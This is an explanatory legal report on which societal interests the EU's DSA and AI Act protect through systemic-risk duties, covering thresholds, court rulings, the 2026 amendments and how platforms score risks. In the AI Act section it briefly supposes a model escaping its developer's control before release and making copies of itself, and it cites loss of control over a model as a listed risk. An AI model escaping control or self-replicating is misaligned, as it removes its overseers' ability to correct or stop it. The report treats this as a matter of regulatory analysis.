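# Which societal interests the EU's systemic-risk duties for platforms and general-purpose AI models protect

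## The two EU laws and the interests each one lists

Two EU laws require technology companies to look for and reduce "systemic risks" in their own products. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 places this duty on the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Act of 2024 places it on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are used in chatbots, coding assistants and other software. In both laws, systemic risks are large-scale risks to goods that a society shares or guarantees to its members, such as public health, security or free expression. These goods are the protected interests, and each law lists its own.

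The CMPF, a research centre on media freedom at the European University Institute, describes the DSA as addressing the platforms that organise public discussion, and the AI Act as regulating the technologies that produce content. When a fake video of a politician circulates online, the AI Act can apply to the company whose model generated it and the DSA to the company whose feed spreads it.

### Platforms and search engines

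The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users post and spreads it to the public, such as a social network, marketplace, video site or app store. Under Article 33, a platform or search engine counts as very large once it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then formally designates the service, and the systemic-risk duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. A service that stays below the threshold for a full year loses the designation. The Commission designated the first group in April 2023, so their duties began that August, before the DSA began to apply generally in February 2024.

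Article 34 contains the central duty. According to the text in Prighter's *Article 34 Risk assessment*, companies must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their service. They must do so at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover the severity and probability of each risk, and how the company's recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices influence it. It must also account for regional and linguistic differences, since a moderation system that works in German may fail in Maltese.

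Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks found in that assessment through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Article 37 makes the company pay for an independent audit every year, and Article 42 makes it publish the assessment, the mitigation measures and the audit report, minus confidential material. In a crisis, Article 36 lets the Commission, on the recommendation of the national regulators' board, require a platform to assess its own contribution to the crisis and act on it. A crisis means a serious threat to public security or public health, so only two of the DSA's many interests can trigger this procedure.

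The Commission alone supervises these duties, while national regulators enforce most of the rest of the DSA. Under Article 74, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### General-purpose AI models

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright and sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems in fields like hiring and credit scoring, but its systemic-risk duties apply only to a small group of general-purpose models. *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many kinds of product. A model enters the stricter tier, for models with systemic risk, if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises whenever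 the leading models improve.

Because nobody can measure such capabilities directly, Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetical steps (additions, multiplications) that a computer performs. The provider, normally the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Under Article 52, the provider can argue that its model does not belong in the tier. The Commission explains that it can lift the presumption if a model is not among the most advanced, and can designate a model below the threshold using criteria in an annex. One of those criteria is reach, and the annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

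Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Article 55 has no equivalent of the DSA's yearly public report, which makes it harder for outsiders to see how a provider has assessed the risks to a given interest.

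The Commission supervises providers through its AI Office. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €100 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €3 billion, half the maximum under the DSA. The €15 million cap applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million.

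### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act, mainly to give companies more time. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postpones most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It postpones nothing for general-purpose models and leaves the definition of systemic risk, the classification rules, the Article 55 duties and the Article 101 fines as they were in 2024.

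Some provisions around the models did change. Under the old Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code of practice by an implementing act. Now it only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The reason given in the preamble is that codes have limited legal effect and give signatories no presumption of conformity. A new Article 4a lets model providers and others process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias.

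The larger change is that the revised Article 75 makes the AI Office the exclusive supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, or belongs to the same corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and regulated products. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine. For these systems it can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose daily penalties. The same institution therefore now oversees platforms, models and many of the AI systems that connect them, though the AI Office's new powers over systems rest on different articles from its powers over models.

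The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. The duties had applied for a year before the Commission could investigate, order corrections or fine anyone (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission can now also demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The European Commission says that during the year before enforcement, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical dialogues with them about their risk assessments.

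Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the amendments were under negotiation, cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The amended Act entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but doesn't specify a figure.

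### Why compute is only a proxy

The entry test for platforms, a user count, measures fairly directly how many people a platform's failures can affect, which is what makes those failures matter to a whole society. The test for general-purpose AI models uses training compute, the amount of arithmetic that went into a model, from which a regulator has to infer what the model can do.

The inference weakens with time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute developers need to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, it would fall about 36-fold in the two years after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so a capability that took 10^25 operations at the start would take about 3 × 10^23 at the end.

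This is less damaging than it looks because the legal test is relative, so a model that only equals the best of 2024 no longer has high-impact capabilities in 2026. But the fixed threshold of 10^25 can now misclassify models in both directions. Some models will cross it while trailing well behind the leaders, and their providers can ask the Commission to lift the presumption. A model that keeps up with the leaders on less compute than the threshold is more worrying, because the Commission can designate it only after someone notices it.

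A model's capabilities also depend on how its developer divides compute between the stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories pace themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The EU's total includes later stages, so this objection does not apply to it. However, the total does not show how a provider divided its operations between the stages, and two models with equal totals may differ widely in what they can do.

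The total also excludes computation that a model uses after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies were turning to "reasoning", where a model works longer on a question before it answers, while regulators still assumed that greater capability came from scaling up pretraining. Caputo also thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, but the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show continued improvement. Even so, the total still misses the computation used for reasoning.

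### The two lists side by side

Article 34(1) of the DSA groups systemic risks into four categories, (a) to (d). Article 3(65) of the AI Act instead gives a single definition, under which a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to one of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it.

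That is brief, but *Recital 110*, as the European Commission publishes it, gives examples. A recital is a numbered paragraph in a law's preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself. The legislators did not sort these examples by interest, so their placement in the right-hand column is a judgement, and several would fit more than one row.

| DSA, Article 34(1) | AI Act, Article 3(65) | Examples from Recital 110 |
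|---|---|---|
| (a) Dissemination of illegal content | Not named | Spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content |
| (b) Fundamental rights, in particular dignity, private and family life, personal data, expression and media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights, consumer protection | Fundamental rights | Harmful bias and discrimination; harm to privacy |
| (c) Civic discourse and electoral processes | Not named | Harm to democratic processes; disinformation that threatens democratic values |
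| (c) Public security | Public security | Offensive cyber capabilities; easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| (d) Public health | Public health | Serious consequences for public health |
| (d) Gender-based violence; protection of minors; a person's physical and mental well-being | Not named | None specific |
| Not named | Safety | Major accidents; interference with critical infrastructure; loss of control over a model |
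| Not named | Society as a whole | Harm to economic security; a chain reaction that affects an entire city, field of activity or community |

Both the DSA and the AI Act name public health, public security and fundamental rights. The DSA is otherwise more specific, naming elections, minors and gender-based violence, which a reader must fit into the AI Act's broader terms. Elections fit easily because Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions democratic processes. A user's mental well-being would have to fall under public health or a fundamental right, and it is less clear that it does.

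The AI Act, in turn, covers "safety", in the sense of accidents and failing infrastructure, and society as a whole, neither of which has a counterpart in Article 34 of the DSA. The DSA's list is somewhat flexible, though. The words "in particular" leave room for rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, beyond the seven entries in category (b). The assessment must also "include" the four categories, which reads more naturally as a minimum than as a closed list.

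### Illegal content stands in for many interests

Category (a) differs in kind from the others because it names a type of conduct, the "dissemination of illegal content". Categories (b), (c) and (d) each concern negative effects on something, such as a right, an election or a person's health. Under (a), the platform does not have to work out whose interest suffers, because a legislature already decided that when it made the content illegal.

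Those decisions protect many different interests. Bans on terrorist propaganda serve public security, bans on counterfeit medicines serve health and trade mark owners, and bans on online trade in protected animals serve wildlife. Article 34(1) does not name property or wildlife, but a platform must assess risks to both if EU or member state law forbids the content. Some of the interests the DSA covers therefore depend on other laws, and they can differ between countries.

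The 2026 amendments prohibit certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A system is banned if its provider intends that output, or if the output is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The preamble lists eight Charter provisions that the ban protects, including human dignity, personal integrity, private life, equality between women and men, and the rights of the child. It also names the two freedoms that the ban restricts, freedom of expression and freedom to conduct a business. An assessor who records such images only as "illegal content" leaves out all of these interests.

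The same item can also fall into several categories. An intimate deepfake on a social network is illegal content under (a), an intrusion on private life under (b) and often gender-based violence under (d). The CMPF notes that disinformation is not illegal as such, but that the DSA's preamble extends the assessment to content that is legal but harmful. For example, a false claim about where to vote may break no law. Category (a) then does not apply, and the platform has to show how the claim affects the election.

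## What makes a risk to an interest systemic

The duties in Article 34 of the DSA and Article 55 of the AI Act cover only "systemic" risks, so the meaning of that word determines how far they protect each listed interest. Product safety law, complaint procedures and the courts deal with most of the small harms that happen on large platforms every day, such as a seller shipping a faulty charger or a moderator deleting a lawful joke. The AI Act defines "systemic" risk, but the DSA does not. No court interpreted the DSA's term substantially until November 2025, more than two years after the first platforms had to start assessing such risks.

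### From bank failures to social harm

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that one institution's failure will bring down others. A bank that collapses cannot repay the banks that lent to it, and some of those may then default. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, quotes George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, who wrote about bank regulation and used the term to mean "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in its individual parts.

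EU law used the term "systemic risk" in a 1998 directive on payment systems and defined it in 2010, after the financial crisis, in the regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board. That definition covers disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2025).

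By then the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had extended the idea to other systems on which society depends, such as health, transport and telecommunications. Its 2003 report, which Hacker and colleagues quote, contrasts systemic risks with car accidents, each of which has only an isolated impact on society. Road accidents kill thousands of Europeans every year, so on this view even a large total of harm doesn't make a risk systemic unless it disrupts something that people share.

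The financial concept of systemic risk only partly fits technology. A banking crisis starts inside the financial system and spreads through links between institutions. Carey points out that many risks of general-purpose AI models arise from how a model interacts with society. For example, a model could help someone flood an election with fake news sites even if neither it nor any other model malfunctions.

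### Risks from a system and risks to a system

Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, sets out two ways to read "systemic". In the first, the word can describe where a risk comes from. A platform is a system of feeds, advertising tools, rules and users, and an otherwise ordinary risk would be systemic because this system produces it. An assessor would look for harm to individuals' rights, as companies already do under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and would also trace how the service spreads that harm.

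This reading has the advantage of familiarity, because fundamental rights belong to individuals and lawyers know how to recognise a violation of one person's privacy. It also fits the wording of Article 34, which requires platforms to assess risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their service.

"Systemic" can also mean that a risk threatens a system in society, such as the flow of news or public debate. Harm to such a system may be spread so thinly that nobody has a personal complaint. If a feed gradually stops showing local news, a town's voters end up knowing less about their council, though no single reader can point to a loss.

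Palumbo gives two arguments for including this kind of harm. First, the preambles of both laws describe large-scale harm to systems that are essential to the good functioning of society. Second, the legislators would have had no reason to create a new category if all that mattered was that a risk originated in a system, because anyone assessing an ordinary risk from a large service must already consider how it spreads. The second argument is only suggestive, since the legislators might have chosen the word "systemic" just to distinguish the duties of very large companies.

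Palumbo concludes that "systemic risk" covers both risks from systems and risks to systems. Very large platforms and advanced models are partly the infrastructure for public debate and other social systems, so an assessor should examine how a service spreads harm as part of assessing the collective damage. Palumbo accepts that other interpretations are plausible and that the choice between them is partly political.

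### What the General Court decided about size

Two online retailers raised this question at the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, when they challenged their designation as very large platforms. One of them, the fashion shop Zalando, sells its own stock alongside that of outside sellers. The company said in a statement, reported by Foo for Reuters, that its "highly curated business model" posed no systemic risk of spreading illegal or harmful content. The Court ruled against it in September 2025. According to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*, the judges held that the Commission could assume all 83 million users were potentially exposed to outside sellers' offers, because it could not separately count the users who saw those offers.

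Amazon argued that banks pose systemic risks because they are interconnected, but that marketplaces cannot, because they do not depend on one another and so form no system. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (November 2025), the General Court replied that the DSA covers dangers to society at large, not risks from membership of a system in that sense. Such dangers are those that could reach "a significant part of the population" of the EU.

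In *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, Palumbo interprets the judgment as defining systemic risk by its large-scale effects rather than its origin in a system. This is right if "system" means what Amazon had in mind, a network of firms in which problems can spread from one to another. But the Court's test does not quite match the idea of harm to a social system either, because it depends mainly on how many people a risk could reach. The judges held that a marketplace with 45 million users may create a systemic risk by exposing a significant part of the EU to illegal content, including offers of dangerous products. A faulty charger injures only the household that buys it, so a million of them might still not be a systemic risk under the OECD's contrast with car accidents, though they very probably are under *Amazon*.

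The Court also relied on Amazon's own rules to reject its argument that risks to elections or health hardly arise on its site because advertisements and reviews there mostly concern products. Amazon's advertising terms expressly ban political campaigning, religious advocacy and discriminatory content, and the company did not deny that users could post such things. The judges also found that effective checks on sellers so far do not rule out the risk that a platform of this size will expose many people to illegal content in future.

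Amazon and a German trade association had proposed qualitative criteria for designation, which would have let the Commission consider what a service does as well as how many people use it. The Commission had rejected such criteria when it drafted the law as slower, costlier and less certain. The Court accepted this under a lenient standard of review, asking only whether the legislators' rule was "manifestly inappropriate". The judgment therefore supports using size to decide who must assess systemic risks, but it does not establish that every platform above the threshold poses every risk on the list.

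A simple threshold can miss serious harm in small countries. A social network that every adult in Finland used would have fewer than six million users and no duties under Article 34, whatever its effect on Finnish elections. Amazon raised this kind of objection, arguing that risks to democracy are national. The Court answered that the EU has a democratic process of its own, and that a platform active in one country with fewer than 45 million users is less likely to pose risks at EU level. That explains why EU law might leave the Finnish network alone, but it doesn't address the harm the network could do in Finland.

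Legal scholars disagree about how much of the financial analogy still holds. Palumbo sees the judgment as giving systemic risk in the DSA a more independent meaning. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, accepts that platforms need not be interconnected but argues that the method of supervision still resembles banking law. In both fields, legislators single out the largest firms, make them act before harm occurs, and receive wide discretion from the courts. The positions are compatible. Someone writing a risk assessment can follow Palumbo and stop looking for contagion between platforms, and Stanescu's comparison helps explain why the judges did not require proof that Amazon had already harmed society.

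Zalando and Amazon both appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists Zalando's six grounds, which include the claims that it is not an online platform at all and that the judges wrongly presumed users' exposure. Tar's *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (2026) reports Amazon's appeal. The Commission won the *Amazon* case but appealed too, because it thinks the lower court should not have let Amazon challenge some of the DSA's provisions in that case.

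In October 2026 the General Court maintained its earlier position and upheld the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, as *Il Tribunale UE conferma* (Baldari, 2026) reports.

### The AI Act's definition, clause by clause

The *Amazon* judgment interprets the DSA, while Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk for general-purpose AI models. Providers that sign the Code of Practice can also consult its list of characteristics of systemic risk. The Act's definition has four parts, each of which excludes some risks.

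The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced ones. This excludes dangers that ordinary models pose just as much, such as spam, which a small, outdated model can write. Hacker and colleagues think the clause may also exclude large-scale discrimination and systematic hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Weaker models produce both, but Recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of systemic risk. One way to reconcile the clause with the recital, which the text permits but does not require, is to treat a risk as specific to advanced capabilities if they make it substantially worse, even when weaker models pose a milder version.

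On a strict reading, a risk could also stop counting as systemic even as it grows. Suppose that only the best models of 2026 can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack, but that by 2028 cheap models can do the same. More people can then get the help, so the danger is greater. But it is no longer specific to the most advanced models, so a provider could argue that it no longer meets the definition.

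The clause ties risk to what a model can do, so it fits poorly with failures that arise between models. Hacker and colleagues describe cases in which several models fail in the same way at once, or AI agents interact badly. They note that research on financial crises has long focused on such interactions rather than on the properties of single components.

Next, the risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". Harm confined to places outside the EU doesn't count. Taken literally, the phrase might also exclude social harm that has no economic effect, and Hacker and colleagues criticise the focus on markets as too narrow. Palumbo doubts that the wording matters much in practice. The EU adopted both laws under its treaty power to remove obstacles to the internal market, and large social harms affect that market indirectly. The rest of the definition supports Palumbo's view, because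 it treats damage to health or fundamental rights as a way of affecting the market.

The impact must be "due to their reach, or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on one of the five listed interests, so either is enough. A model with a few hundred users can meet this part of the definition through the damage those users could do, and Palumbo likewise concludes that a provider with a small customer base can generate systemic risks. Reach can qualify a model with a huge number of users even without a demonstrated effect on any of the five interests. An assessor who relies on reach must still name some harm, because the Act elsewhere defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The clause excludes a little-used model whose dangers nobody could reasonably foresee.

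Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider through the companies that build products on it to their customers. A risk qualifies if, for example, a coding model repeatedly inserts the same security flaw, since thousands of programs may then contain it. If one company installs a model badly and loses its own data, the risk does not qualify because the harm spreads no further. This part of the definition is the closest to financial contagion, although the harm passes from a supplier to its customers rather than between competitors.

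The value-chain clause is hard to reconcile with Article 55, which also requires providers to assess risks from a model's development. A model that escapes its developer's control before release has no customers and hardly any value chain. The words "can be" reduce the problem, because they require only potential spread. But an assessor still has to stretch "value chain" to cover stolen copies of a model or copies it makes of itself.

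### The missing theory of social failure

Even with a definition, an assessor has to judge when a right or an institution is in systemic danger. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario (2025), in *Regulating the Undefined*, object that no unified theory of systemic risk exists for society as an interconnected system. Palumbo, who reports the argument, agrees that this leaves a gap in knowledge as well as in law. A bank supervisor can map who owes money to whom and estimate how far one default would spread, but nobody has a comparable map of how a change in a recommender system could lead to angrier posts and then to a weaker democracy.

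Loi and colleagues also describe a "convergence problem". The literature survey in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* links it to the variety of disciplines, methods and data sources involved. A political scientist who surveys voters and an engineer who audits the feed may reach opposite conclusions about the same platform, and the DSA has no rule for choosing between them.

Carey argues that under the AI Act, companies in practice end up deciding what counts as a systemic risk. In Carey's view, the term stands in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models will do, and compliance may make the risks appear controlled while it remains unsettled whether they exist and how large they are.

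Palumbo suggests starting from the EU treaties and the Charter, which recognise democracy, public health and fundamental rights as worth protecting. This helps to identify the relevant systems but, as Palumbo admits, does not explain how digital services threaten them. The CMPF reports a common working definition of systemic risks as those that pervasively affect society at large. This definition excludes isolated harms but leaves "pervasively" undefined. *It will be what we want it to be* (Correia de Carvalho, 2025) treats the concept as contested.

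Hacker and colleagues propose the most usable test, which has four criteria: the scale and scope of the expected damage, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether the harm may be irreversible, and whether the situation is complex enough for effects to cascade. The faulty chargers score high on scale but low on the other three, since a recall can stop further injuries and one household's fire does not cause another's. A loss of trust in election results scores high on all four. The criteria have no thresholds, so two careful assessors could still disagree about a middling case, but they could identify where they disagree.

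The vagueness is partly deliberate. In *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance*, Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte (2025) explain that the DSA's open wording lets companies and the Commission learn from successive assessments. But they object that platforms may restrict lawful speech to reduce undefined risks, even though European human rights law requires restrictions on expression to be precise enough for people to foresee their consequences. They want the Commission to publish a working definition of systemic risk.

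The *Amazon* judgment does not resolve this objection, because nobody in the case argued that a user had lost the freedom to speak because "systemic risk" has no definition. The German trade association in the case complained that the duties were vague, and the judges answered that it had not shown how this prevented the duties from helping consumers, but that exchange concerned a company's freedom to conduct a business.

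The missing theory matters more for some interests than for others. An assessor can tell without a model of society that a contaminated medicine on sale to millions is a serious risk to public health, because doctors can trace and count the injuries. Civic discourse has no agreed unit of harm, so Loi and colleagues' objection applies fully there.

### Three test cases

Suppose a user falsely accuses a named plumber of theft, and a few hundred neighbours read the post. The post is illegal content if it is defamatory under national law, but that does not make it a systemic risk. According to PPC Land's *systemic risk*, a single illegal item is a moderation issue, while the risk is systemic if the platform's recommender system, advertising and interface combine to spread such material at scale. The plumber can report the post or sue. Eder (2024) similarly distinguishes remedies, which protect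 individual users' rights, from risk assessments, which address harm to society.

The case becomes harder if the feed shows the post to 50 million people. The risk now clearly comes from the system, and a significant part of the EU's population has seen illegal content. But the victim is one person, whose reputation is not a social system, whereas a dangerous product would put the viewers themselves at risk. The post is still better seen as a private wrong, though a very grave one. It is also evidence of how the feed works. If the feed promotes accusations because they attract clicks, many other people are at risk, and the platform should assess that pattern.

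Suppose a platform with 45 million EU users wrongly closes 10,000 accounts. That is one user in 4,500, far from a significant part of the population. But if a single faulty filter caused the closures, they stem from the functioning of the service, so they belong in the assessment on the reading that looks to a risk's origin. Applying a test based on harm to social systems requires knowing whose accounts were closed and when. Ten thousand random closures would barely affect public debate, but if most of the accounts belonged to journalists or to speakers of one minority language, a whole community could be shut out of that debate just before an election.

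The number of closures is also the wrong figure to compare with the population, because the filter that misjudged 10,000 people runs on all 45 million accounts, and the judges in *Amazon* considered what a platform might do in future. The platform should therefore assess the filter, even if it concludes that the remaining risk is small. Restoring each account on appeal would help the affected users but would not show why the filter failed.

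The same episode would probably fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, even if the filter ran on an advanced general-purpose model. Much simpler software also closes accounts by mistake, so the risk is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities.

The last case is a model with only a few hundred EU users that could greatly help someone attack a power grid. The DSA's duties do not apply to it, because a service with so few users cannot be a very large platform. Under the AI Act, the low number of users does not matter if the harm to public security is reasonably foreseeable. A blackout would affect the market as well as a system on which everyone depends. The risk is also specific to high-impact capabilities if older models could not give similar help.

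The definition's requirement of propagation "at scale across the value chain" is more sensibly read as a test of whether the dangerous capability could spread, for instance through a customer who builds the model into a hacking tool and sells it. The provider's best argument would be that one attacker with one subscription does not meet the requirement, because the harm spreads through the grid and not through products built on the model. Read that strictly, though, the definition would exclude many of the weapons and cyberattack risks that Recital 110 names as examples. The provider could limit the capability's spread by vetting its few hundred customers and forbidding resale, but those steps are mitigation, and it would have to assess the risk before relying on them.

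## How platforms rate risks to these interests

Under the DSA, companies make the first assessment of the risks their own services pose to the protected interests. Article 34 sets no scale for the severity or probability of a risk and no formula for combining the two. Recital 79 gives a few examples of what makes an effect serious: how many people it could reach, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. Companies have devised the rest of their rating methods themselves, so two companies' ratings of the same kind of harm can be impossible to compare.

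### Identifying a risk and its causes

A company starts by listing its risks, in practice by subdividing the four categories in Article 34(1). Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, examined the first two rounds of reports from social media platforms and found that very few define "systemic risk". Meta made the main addition to the legal categories, "Deceptive and Misleading", which covers fraud and similar conduct on Facebook and Instagram.

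Companies also differ in where they think a risk comes from. The second annual report of the European Board for Digital Services (2026), the body in which national regulators work together on the DSA, reproduces excerpts from the 2025 assessments. Booking.com describes "ill-intended users" who might promote drugs or offer unlicensed accommodation. Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, points to traders outside the EU who don't know its product laws and list unsafe goods inadvertently. Apple's list for its App Store includes "bait-and-switch" apps, which are presented as one thing and turn out to be another. Training sellers might help with the traders Temu describes, but it wouldn't stop users who intend harm. In all three excerpts, though, the risk comes from what people outside the company do on the service.

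Article 34(2) also requires companies to examine five features of their service. For example, a hypothetical social network with 60 million monthly users in the EU, 4 million of them minors, would examine these features when assessing the risk that criminals obtain intimate pictures from teenagers and then blackmail them.

The network's recommender system may suggest teenagers' accounts to adult strangers. Its content moderation may recognise known images but miss threats in private messages. Its terms and conditions ban blackmail, but enforcement is weak if a banned user can open a new account within minutes. If its data practices leave lists of friends public, a blackmailer can use them to choose whom to threaten to send the pictures to. Advertising, the remaining feature, probably contributes little here, and the company can say so. The company must also consider deliberate manipulation,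 such as networks of fake accounts.

### Scoring likelihood and severity

Most companies then rate each risk separately for probability and severity. Watolla's comparison of the 2024 reports shows that their methods differ widely, even among similar services.

| Company | What severity depends on | Severity levels | What probability depends on | Probability levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Number of people affected; whether the impact is individual or societal; type of harm; who suffers it | 5 | Likelihood and historical volume | 4 |
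| X | Scope, scale and remediability | 5 | Not broken down in Watolla's comparison | 4 |
| Google | Scope and remediability | No scale | Likelihood and frequency | No scale |

Snapchat uses three levels for both, and Pinterest uses four for severity. A severity rating of 3 is therefore the highest on Snapchat but the middle one on TikTok. Readers can also misread shared terms. TikTok uses "scale" for the range from individual to societal impact, while in human-rights practice it means how grave the harm is for the people who suffer it.

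Companies usually rate each risk twice. The inherent rating describes the risk without any safeguards, and the residual rating describes the risk that remains with the company's existing safeguards in place. The difference between the two is the company's estimate of how well its safeguards work.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the network compares the blackmail of teenagers with advertisements that show a false earlier price, a common but mild harm that leads buyers to overpay by about €4. The network rates likelihood by prevalence, the share of its 60 million users affected in a year. Level 1 is below 0.01%, level 2 goes up to 0.1%, level 3 up to 1%, level 4 up to 10%, and level 5 is anything higher. It also rates severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. All the figures are invented.

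| | False discounts | Blackmail of teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Victims per year without any measures | 9,000,000 (15%) | 3,000 (0.005%) |
| Victims per year with existing measures | 3,000,000 (5%) | 600 (0.001%) |
| Likelihood level, without and with measures | 5, then 4 | 1, then 1 |
| Severity level | 2 | 5 |
| Inherent score | 10 | 5 |
| Residual score | 8 | 5 |

The false discounts rank above the blackmail both before and after the company accounts for its existing measures. Those measures cut the number of teenage victims from 3,000 to 600, but the score does not reflect this reduction because both numbers fall into the lowest band.

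The choice of denominator alone can reverse this order. The 600 victims are 0.001% of all users but 0.015% of the 4 million minors. If the company divides by the number of minors, the blackmail moves up to level 2 and scores 10, ahead of the discounts at 8.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard for companies, offer a better-founded approach. Under them, severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people suffer it) and remediability (how fully the victims can be restored to their earlier position). If the network rated each criterion from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst, and averaged the ratings, the discounts would get 1 for scale, 4 for scope and 1 for remediability, since a refund repairs the damage, for an average of 2. The blackmail would get 5, 1 and 5, an average of about 3.7.

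If the company still multiplies by prevalence, the new criteria leave the discounts at 8 and lower the blackmail to 3.7, because the small number of victims reduces the blackmail's score twice, once as scope and once as prevalence. The ranking changes only if the company defines likelihood as the chance that the harm will occur at all in the coming year. Both harms are practically certain to occur, so both get a 5 for likelihood, and the scores become 10 for the discounts and about 18 for the blackmail.

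TikTok's criteria allow the same double counting because severity includes the number of people affected and probability includes historical volume. Whether this distorts TikTok's results depends on how the company weights the criteria.

Arithmetic cannot prove the second ranking right. The false discounts cost users €12 million a year in total, and a consumer agency might reasonably want to deal with them first. But a company that ranks by prevalence is also making a moral choice, and readers would have trouble seeing that choice in the final score.

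Residual ratings can obscure differences between risks as much as inherent ratings can. According to Watolla, Meta's 2024 report on Facebook put the inherent risk of child sexual abuse material at tier 5, hate speech at tier 4 and intellectual property infringement at tier 2. After mitigation, all three were rated tier 2. Someone who read only the residual ratings would conclude that abuse images and pirated films now pose an equal risk on Facebook. That might be defensible if the ratings measured only how often each gets past the filters, but it is a strange conclusion about the harm each does when it gets through.

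### Mitigation, audit and publication

The invented network might then stop strangers from messaging minors by default. That would make blackmail harder, but it would also cut off a teenager looking for others with the same rare illness. The company must weigh such effects on fundamental rights before it chooses a measure. Under Recital 90, it should also test its assumptions with the groups most affected, involving their representatives "where appropriate". If the company relied on that phrase and consulted no teenagers, it might never learn that the measure cuts some of them off from others with their illness.

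Within a month of receiving the yearly audit report, the company must write an implementation report explaining what it has done about the auditor's recommendations. Auditors can catch a missing step or an unsupported claim, but the DSA gives them no common scale for judging whether a severity rating of 3, for example, is too low.

The public sees platforms' risk assessments and audits late. The first platforms owed their assessments in August 2023, but *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) dates the publication of those assessments and audits to around December 2024, so outsiders were reading about services as they had been more than a year earlier. The European Commission also refused to give the public access to a large social media company's risk assessment. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration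 in that refusal.

### What the Board's annual reports add

Article 35(2) requires the European Board for Digital Services, in cooperation with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them. The Board adopted its second report on 1 July 2026, according to *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026), a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The report covers assessments that 23 very large platforms and 2 search engines submitted between 17 February 2025 and 16 February 2026.

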